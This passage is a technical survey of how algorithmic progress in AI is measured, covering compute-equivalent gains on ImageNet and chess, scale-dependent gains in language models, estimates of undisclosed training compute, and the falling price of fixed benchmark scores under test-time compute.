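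There are two reasons not to generalise from this figure. First, Hippke used games of 30 seconds or less. Second, since 2020 Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network, which its developers trained in advance. The match equalised the compute for choosing moves but did not count the compute for training that network. Christiano had wanted experimenters to exclude learned knowledge of this kind, or at least measure its influence, if the old engine's developers could not have obtained enough compute to produce it. A study by Adamczewski, summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software over the longer history of computer chess.

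### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain using AlexNet's result on ImageNet as the fixed score. AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained more than a dozen later networks, mostly using open-source versions, until each reached that score. Compute is proportional to the operations per image times the number of passes through the training images, as the table shows.

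| Network | Passes needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0 needed about 22 times fewer passes and half the calculation per image, which gives the factor of 44. OpenAI, where both researchers worked, put the totals at 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The compute requirement halved every 16 months on average. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. Multiplied together, the two gains would have made training a network to AlexNet's level nearly 500 times cheaper.

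Models with higher final accuracy were not always more efficient. VGG-11 eventually became more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's level. It would therefore appear in a list of accuracy records but not in a list of efficiency records.

Hernandez and Brown found faster gains on some other tasks. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched the strength of AlphaGo Zero, from one year earlier, with about an eighth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the Go result came mainly from a single research group over a short period, so it may not represent a long-term trend.

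They also multiplied their 25-fold gain in efficiency by an estimated 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. This gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the amount that 2012 methods would have needed to match the newer runs. They called the combined estimate speculative. It assumes that a gain measured on a small image classifier also applied to training runs many thousands of times larger.

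However, a count that starts with AlexNet leaves out the progress AlexNet represented. Nobody knows how much compute earlier methods would have needed to reach 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the advances that first make a capability possible are usually larger than the savings that follow, and that 44 may therefore greatly understate progress in image classification.

### Choosing the score

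The factor of 44 depends on where the researchers set the target. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes and gained another 0.3 percentage points over the other 28. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30.

Erdil and Besiroglu examined a wider range of scores, using the share of images for which a network's single best guess is right.

| Accuracy to reach | Time for the required compute to halve |
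|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

They conclude that the choice of threshold can change the estimated rate of progress by a factor of about ten. An old method can reach an easy target by using more compute, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach one near the current record. The estimate barely changes between targets of 60% and 80%, and nearly all the instability comes from the last few points. Hernandez and Brown also found similar halving times, 16 and 17 months, for two targets well below the record. A target that several generations of systems have passed comfortably is therefore safer than one that only the newest can reach, though it reveals less about the newest systems.

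Grace found a milder version of the same effect in SAT solving. Solving times fell by 24% a year for problems that initially took more than 100 seconds, but only 9% a year for those that took less than one second. Researchers can show this dependence by reporting results at several scores, or they can fit a statistical model to many systems at once, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for their main estimate.

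### Operations, seconds and dollars

A FLOP count does not depend on the machine, so researchers can compare a 2012 network with a 2019 one without needing a 2012 computer. But it misses any improvement that makes the same operations run faster. For example, FlashAttention, a way of computing one part of a Transformer, shortens training by moving less data between a chip's memory and its processing units, but it does not reduce the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown left out gains from faster low-level software and from lower-precision arithmetic, in which each operation handles fewer digits and takes less time.

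Measuring seconds on a fixed machine captures such savings, but the result then depends on the machine. In the SAT experiment, which measured seconds, MapleSat19 ranked first on one computer and behind its two modern rivals on the other. Timing an old method is also difficult if the researcher has to rewrite it with modern tools. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded rewritten versions of old networks from their data, partly because these may benefit from newer software libraries. They argue that this problem may have led Hernandez and Brown to underestimate progress. The objection is stronger for measurements of time than for FLOP counts, since a faster library performs the same number of operations. But rewriting can also affect a FLOP count. Hernandez and Brown believed that their version of AlexNet began training from better initial settings than the original, which could have reduced the number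 of passes it needed.

Dollar costs also fall when hardware gets cheaper. The FLOP needed to match ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years. In DawnBench, a public contest, the cost of training to the same accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in a much shorter time. Newer chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip all contributed to that fall.

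Comparing compute across machines also requires converting between chips, and clock speed is a poor basis for this. Stockfish 8 examined about 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 and 127,000 on a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999. The clock was less than seven times faster, but the program ran 20 times faster. In 2020 Hippke converted between chips using published counts of instructions per second, and estimated that an ordinary computer could have played at Kasparov's level in 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used measured speeds of Stockfish instead, which moved the estimate to 1997. A conversion based on the program itself is more reliable, but it applies only to that program. Conversion is even harder for neural networks, because they run best on graphics chips that older computers lacked.

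### Final runs, experiments and unsuitable scales

Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of each network. This matters most for EfficientNet, because its designers found its layout with an automatic search over many candidates, and the 0.069 teraflop/s-days do not include that search. Without EfficientNet the gain would still have been 25-fold, so the omission affects the headline figure but the gain is large either way. Counting only final runs can also understate progress, because some new methods work well under a wide range of settings and so require fewer trial runs.

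Counting every experiment is complicated because later developers reuse what earlier ones learned. For example, anyone can now train EfficientNet-b0 without repeating the search. The compute used in the final run is therefore a suitable estimate of what it takes to copy a known method. An estimate of what it takes to discover one should also include the failed experiments, and the total can be many times larger, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests.

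Equal compute can also put one of the methods at a disadvantage, because developers design a system for the machines they expect to use. Grasp, for example, could not have been tested on a 2019 server. AlexNet was tuned for the score it reached, whereas most of its successors aimed at much higher accuracy and were too large to match AlexNet's score efficiently. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, its efficiency at reaching that score improved 2.1-fold. They also made the size of the training steps shrink more smoothly, which often made newer networks two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's score, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy.

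A researcher could allow each method some retuning before the comparison, but there is no obvious limit to how much, and with enough changes the old method becomes a new one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. He cut its error rate by more than half without more data or compute. A small modern Transformer performed poorly with the same compute, which is one sign that the gain from a method can vary with scale.

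### Estimating compute that developers do not publish

Hernandez and Brown hoped that reporting training efficiency would become standard, and OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would keep public records of it. The leading developers now generally don't disclose how much compute they used to train their strongest models, so the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 had to rely on estimates for the largest runs and for GPT-5.

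Outsiders estimate the missing figures in two ways, both of which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. If they know the model's design, they can count its operations:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

Training a network involves a forward pass, which processes an example, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the network's parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so the two together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone. A language model's forward pass uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so its training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers who release a model's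 parameters often publish its parameter and token counts. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the analyst counts only those.

If the design is secret, analysts can start from the hardware:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3 when they could not work it out. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With a utilisation of 0.3, the run uses 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A utilisation of 0.2 would give 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 0.5 would give 4.3 × 10²⁵, so this assumption can change the estimate by a factor of 2.5. For a closed model, the number of chips and the length of the run may also be guesses, and the errors multiply.

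Counting operations on the training examples leaves out the compute used to produce those examples, which for AlphaGo Zero came from millions of games of self-play. An estimate from hardware may include failed or restarted runs if the analyst knows only how long the developer used the chips.

These errors carry over into a compute-equivalent gain because the gain is a ratio of two amounts of compute. Suppose an analyst estimates a gain of 4, but each system's compute figure could be double or half the true value. The real gain could then be anywhere from 1, meaning the newer method is no more efficient than the old one, to 16.

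## Why the measured gain changes with scale and with the system compared

Two analysts with exact compute figures for the same pair of methods can correctly report different gains, as in Christiano's hypothetical chess example. This happens in practice with language models, where the differences are large enough to change most estimates of how fast algorithms improve.

### The gain as a function of compute

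In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT replace the single gain with a function of compute, f(C), which is different from the performance function f used earlier. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C / f(C). One experiment at any size is enough to find f(C) if it is constant. If it varies with C, the change of method is a scale-dependent improvement, and no single multiplier describes it.

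A small difference between two scaling laws is enough to produce one. Suppose the old method's error is proportional to C^(−0.05) and the new method's to C^(−0.06), with C counted in multiples of the compute at which they tie. Setting the errors equal gives

C^(−0.05) = (C / f(C))^(−0.06), so f(C) = C^(1/6)

The old and new methods perform equally well at one level of compute. At a million times that level, the gain f(C) is 10, and at a trillion times it is 100. At a millionth of that level, the gain is 0.1, so the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one to perform as well. A researcher who tested the new method only at that small scale would discard it.

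In this definition, C is the old method's compute. If C is instead the new method's compute, as in the previous section, the gain in this example is C^(1/5), which is about 16 when C is a million and about 250 when C is a trillion. The two definitions agree when the gain is constant. Otherwise, "a gain of 100 at 10²² FLOP" is ambiguous unless the analyst says which system used that much compute.

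Gains can also shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. The best ones beat AdamW, the standard choice, but their advantage fell to a factor of 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports Transformer variants whose gains grow with compute, but notes that constant gains are more common.

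### Techniques tested at one size

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) implies that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach's team trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is a model's error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

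The gain from each component was far smaller than the overall estimate. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from a change to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The AdamW optimiser gave 1.67 over a simpler one, and rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding the order of tokens, gave 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

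The separate factors also overstated the total gain. Multiplying them together, including the factor for switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Nearly all the excess came from four changes made to Transformers after 2017, which should have given a combined 3.55-fold gain but gave only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because the parts don't suit each other. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7 respectively.

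In KataGo, by contrast, multiplying the separately measured factors gave much less than the total saving. Neither result supports the common practice of multiplying published gains to estimate overall progress.

### Techniques tested at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides techniques into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains with little compute and with more, and compute-dependent ones, which give little benefit or do harm until compute increases.

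Sanderson's team put the Transformer in the compute-dependent class and estimated its gain at 20 to 50, using translation results from the paper that introduced it. The basic Transformer was trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and matched or beat a system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger Transformer performed about as well as a group of networks trained with 52 times as much compute. These comparisons show that the gain was large in 2017, but not that it grows with compute. To support that second claim, the team relied on earlier work that found LSTMs more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

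They then tested several techniques on small GPT-2-style models of two sizes. Each gain is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
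| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The top two techniques reduce the computation needed for attention, the step in which a Transformer compares tokens. Sanderson and colleagues classed both as compute-dependent. Both harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one, which they regard as support for their classification. But neither technique beat the baseline by their measure, so the experiment doesn't show a benefit that appears with scale. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.418 against 3.542), which by the team's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

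The combined gain of three supposedly compute-independent techniques fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. They still helped at both sizes, which supports the team's argument that hardware limits would not stop all progress. However, a gain of 3.5 in a very small model is a poor guide to the gain in a large one.

In the Sanderson team's experiments, the separate gains multiplied to nearly the combined gain. In the smaller model, their product was 3.65 and the combined gain was 3.48. The team added techniques to an old baseline, whereas Gundlach's team removed them from a modern design. That may explain why only Gundlach's team found a large discrepancy between the product and the combined gain.

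### LSTMs and Transformers over a range of sizes

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads tokens one after another and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and about 20 million for LSTMs. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer without the four later changes. They fitted each family's best results to

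L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and 1.9 is their estimate of the part no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

| Design | α | Fall in removable loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and, based on the fitted curves, roughly 25 at a loss of 4.4. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

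The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel, and the team treats the gain from the four later changes as constant. The small difference between the curves' exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, would still roughly double that gain between 10¹⁶ and 10²³ FLOP, but the gain over LSTMs grows much more.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

Another scale-dependent improvement required no new network design. A developer with a fixed compute budget must trade off model size against the number of training tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to enlarge the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

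Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the change instead of measuring it. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct:

L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each budget, they calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, then the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split.

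At 10²³ FLOP, for example, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The best split under Hoffmann's formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Under that formula, an optimally split model would match the Kaplan model's loss with about a seventh of the compute.

| Budget under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
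| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

The gain first shrinks and then grows as compute increases, so it is not a simple power of compute. Later studies traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models. His rule is nearly optimal around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so experiments near that size could hardly have revealed the error. The calculation probably overstates the historical gain to the extent that developers did not follow his rule exactly.

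### Reconstructing the 22,000-fold estimate

The team combined the gains from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the Chinchilla correction and the smaller techniques, and reduced the result to account for overlap. They added a factor of 2 from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The total is 3,360 when extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the level their trend line gives for notable models in 2023. This leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained from the original 22,000. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the 3,360.

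An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, and several replies use its figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, accepted the main argument but described it as puzzling that so little seemed to be left for improvements the paper had omitted, such as methods for handling long texts. The current version's lower total leaves more room for them.

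The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) cites one study that estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Each study found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the reconstruction should include mixture-of-experts as a third scale-dependent improvement, and even less of the historical progress came from gains that don't depend on scale.

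### The choice of reference system

An analyst could report rapid algorithmic progress or none for the same models, depending only on the reference system. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year and changes only the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, if compute grows at its historical rate, the gain of these models over LSTMs increases by about 63% a year. Their gain over dense Transformers, which use every parameter on every token, stays at 2, so measured progress against them is zero.

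Under the invented scaling laws, the gain measured at the new method's compute was C^(1/5), so it grows as compute grows, even if the method stays the same. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 5^(1/5), or 38% a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the gain grows 20% a year, and if compute is constant, the gain does not grow.

The figure of zero growth against dense Transformers was assumed, not measured, because the team used a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. If that gain also increases with compute, the figure would be above zero. The measured gain would still depend on the reference system, since a developer who compared this year's design with an identical one from last year would find no gain.

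The measured gain of Transformers over LSTMs also depends on which LSTM is used. The team used a standard design from before 2018 because they wanted to explain historical progress. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reaches a lower training loss than Transformers with the same compute. The gain can therefore be in the thousands when measured against the older design, but below 1 against the redesigned one.

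### How far small experiments can be extrapolated

At six operations per parameter per token, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The reconstruction extends the curve to about 10²² FLOP, roughly 50,000 times as much compute. The LSTM curve has to extend further still, because a gain of 3,360 means that an LSTM would need over 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train one, to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP.

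The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM depends on which model's compute is counted. With the published exponents, the gain is roughly 3,000-fold if the Transformer uses 10²² FLOP, but only about 300-fold if the LSTM does. The total of 3,360 seems to be based on the Transformer's compute, although the paper defines f(C) using the older method's compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested how the total depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they made the gap 25% smaller or larger while keeping the curves fixed at the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing the curves there, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They reasonably prefer the narrower range, which still spans a factor of 74, since the other calculation also changes the losses at sizes where they had measurements.

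The fitted exponents have confidence intervals of at most ±0.001, but these only describe how well a straight line fits the small runs, not whether the line stays straight at larger scales. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that loss fell steeply with compute at small scale and more gradually at large scale. The steep exponent varied somewhat between optimisers, while the gradual one was nearly the same for all. If network designs behave similarly, small runs would exaggerate the advantage of Transformers at large scale. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that the way the gain depends on scale might itself change with scale.

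Other evidence on exponents is mixed. Gundlach's team cites a study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with compute than LSTMs, but also a comparison of translation models, including a hybrid of the two designs, in which the exponent for data barely changed. It seems well supported that a Transformer's advantage over an old LSTM grows with compute, but the factor of 3,360 is much less certain.

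Scale dependence also does not explain some recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause.

### Subtracting hardware from progress

Brundage's proposal to adjust for hardware suggests subtracting the effect of extra compute and crediting the rest of the gain to the algorithm. The invented scaling laws show the problem with this. If the error is 1 at the point where the methods tie, and a developer switches to the new method and also uses a million times as much compute, the error falls to 0.44.

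With the old method, the extra compute would have reduced the error to 0.50, so subtraction attributes the remaining 0.06, about a tenth of the improvement, to the new method. Switching methods at the original compute would have changed nothing, so with the new method, the extra compute accounts for the entire fall from 1 to 0.44. Yet without the new method, the developer would have needed 16 times as much compute to reach 0.44. All three statements are true, but they describe different comparisons. The SAT experiment had the same difficulty.

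An analyst can still adjust for compute, but needs to state the reference system and the amount of compute. A forecast of progress without further growth in compute should use the gain at constant compute. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold total gain between 2017 and 2025 with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, so a forecaster who expects no comparable switch should predict even slower progress.

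Some proposals to cap the size of training runs assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which would soon make any fixed cap ineffective. Forethought argues that a cap would remain effective for longer if much of that fall depended on growing compute.

The historical gain at constant compute may underestimate progress under a long-term limit on compute, because developers choose what to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were scaling up compute. Under a long-term limit, they might instead have looked for better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories partly do today. Data from a period when compute grew every year cannot show how much they would have found.

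## Holding test-time compute equal

Two models trained with the same compute can use very different amounts of compute to answer a question. AlphaGo's rating rose by nearly 1,000 Elo points when DeepMind ran it on a large cluster instead of a machine with one GPU, and developers can now raise a language model's score similarly by using more compute per question. An analyst who equalises only training compute may wrongly attribute such gains to a better model.

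### One model, many scores

A language model can reason longer before it answers. It can also answer the same question many times and have a program pick one answer, for example by majority vote. Or it can work as an agent, taking actions such as running code, reading the results and trying again, sometimes for hours. All of these methods take compute, so a model has a curve of score against test-time compute, and a published score is one point on that curve.

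The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives such a curve for MMMU, a test of university-level questions that include images.

| Most tokens the model could generate | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.6% |
| 2K | 67.7% |
| 4K | 72.3% |
| 8K | 75.2% |
| 16K | 76.0% |

The last doubling added less than one point. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 68.9%, which was better than it did with reasoning at the two smallest budgets. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found the same pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Direct answers scored higher at budgets of up to 1,024 tokens, and reasoning overtook them somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048. This is mainly because a small budget often runs out before the model finishes reasoning. On questions about dates, reasoning was 30 points ahead at 2,048 tokens, but on questions about causes it never caught up.

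On some tasks, reasoning hardly helps, however much compute it uses. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a test of how well models find relevant documents, four of six models did as well or better with reasoning disabled, while generating 54–96% fewer tokens.

Repeated attempts can keep raising a score for much longer if a program can check the answers. In a July 2026 note, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. AlphaCode solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Without an automatic check, someone or something has to choose among the answers. METR also cites a 2024 study which found that common ways of choosing stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

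### When the curves cross

Suppose two hypothetical models take the same test with different amounts of spending per question.

| Spending per question | Model X (older) | Model Y (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 60 | 50 |
| $0.10 | 64 | 60 |
| $1 | 68 | 70 |
| $10 | 72 | 80 |
| $100 | 76 | 90 |

X scores higher below about $0.46 a question, and Y scores higher above it. If X's developer published its score at $0.10 a question and Y's developer published at $10, the record would rise 16 points, from 64 to 80. At $10, Y scores 8 points higher than X, so the change of model and the extra spending each account for half of the rise. At $0.10, Y scores 4 points lower than X, so the extra spending accounts for more than the whole rise.

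Fixing the score instead of the budget leaves the same problem, because the result depends on which score is chosen. Y needs ten times as much money as X to reach 60, but less than a sixth as much to reach 72. X would need over $300,000 a question to reach 90 if its curve continued that far, and in practice it might never get there. Gains that vary with training compute pose the same difficulty, but with test-time compute an evaluator can often measure both curves by rerunning the models with other budgets.

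### The price of a fixed score

The largest attempt to measure test-time efficiency over time, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), measures it by price. It estimates how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI, by the lowest price per token on archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

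Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. But reasoning models use many more tokens, so an answer can become more expensive even as each token gets cheaper. Counting the tokens used for each answer corrects for this.

Gundlach's team then fitted a regression:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

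The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where points are harder to gain. The time t is in years, so β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. The main analysis excludes any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower price. The remaining models are labeled "best-value" in the table.

| Benchmark and models | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | After removing hardware gains |
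|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, best-value | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, best-value open models | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, all open models | 1.2-fold | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.85 |
| AIME (competition mathematics), best-value | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 8.2 |
| AIME, best-value open models | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 | 3.3 |
| AIME, all open models | 2.7-fold | 1.4 to 5.2 | 1.9 |
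| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), best-value | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 3.3 |

The main result is a fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench figure is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

Prices may fall partly because competition makes sellers accept lower profits. To reduce this effect, the team looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The team then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3-fold a year on the two benchmarks with enough open models. They call this remainder algorithmic progress, a term they use broadly to include better training data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

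Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in the hardware step. They assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so they divide by 1.43. The title of the source they cite says that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and leave about 3.5-fold. A bigger uncertainty is that memory and the connections between chips affect a running model's speed as much as arithmetic does. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. If chips were already improving in this way in 2024 and 2025, some of the 3-fold remainder is due to hardware.

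The result depends most on the choice of models. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the 1.43-fold that the team attributes to hardware. Adjusting for hardware gives 0.85, which taken literally would mean that algorithms became slightly less efficient, though the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models were aiming at something else, such as speed. That is plausible, but the filter also removes every new model that failed to improve on an older one. The 3-fold figure therefore describes the best deal available to a buyer who keeps switching models, not the typical new open model.

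The same data can show how much scores improved at a fixed price. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but only by 0.68 when the regression held price constant. About half of the progress came with higher spending. On the other two benchmarks, holding price constant lowered the rate by less than a fifth. The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model set a record on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

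### List prices and completed tasks

Prices are an imperfect measure of compute even when the tokens are counted. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the price of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. It fell by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a level, and by 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman did not test that explanation. As Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out, the cost of producing that performance need not have fallen at the same rate.

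*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a different method and found a much slower decline. Its index tracks the list prices of all models on sale and adjusts them for capability, which Zhu estimates from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about the same.

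A 40% fall is a factor of 1.7, far below 5-fold to 10-fold. One reason for the gap is that Zhu averages over the whole market, while Gundlach's team follows the best deals. But in Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. The period also matters, since his index did not fall at all between January and July 2026. The results also depend on the capability scale. Zhu suspected that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models had leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them on the scale and cut his estimates of the yearly fall, in some versions by more than half.

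Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which comes closer to test-time compute because it includes the number of tokens a model uses. He concluded that the data do not establish a decline, and withdrew the per-task result reported in the first version of his paper. Two of his three series rise and one falls, but the interval for each trend includes zero. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month. His sample covers only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest at some level of performance. Given these limits, his result is not evidence against their 13-fold fall or the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

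List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers often get, a weakness that affects all these studies. Zhu notes that the public record does not show these discounts. If they grew, the prices buyers paid fell faster than list prices.

### When extra spending keeps helping

Evaluators often give a model enough tokens for its score to level off, and report that score. In a note, METR asks what they should report when the score never levels off. One answer is the slope of the curve, or how many points a model gains for every tenfold increase in spending. In the invented example, X gains 4 points and Y gains 10.

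Another approach is to assign a dollar value to each point and subtract the cost of compute. If a point is worth 10 cents per question, the best budget is about $0.17 for X and $0.43 for Y. After costs, X scores 63.2 points and Y 62.0. If a point is worth $1, both should spend ten times as much, and Y leads 72.0 to 67.2. The ranking still depends on how much the answers are worth, but a user may be able to estimate that.

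METR also describes measures that compare agents with human work. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as people given the same money. If people score 30 for $1 of work, 60 for $10 and 90 for $100, X's horizon is about $29 and Y's is $100. This measure uses the whole curve, but it has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget.

The curves are hard to measure because a person who expects to work for a week starts differently from one who has a day, and an agent may too. Stopping a long run early is therefore an unfair test of what the agent could do with a small budget. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how their work will be scored.

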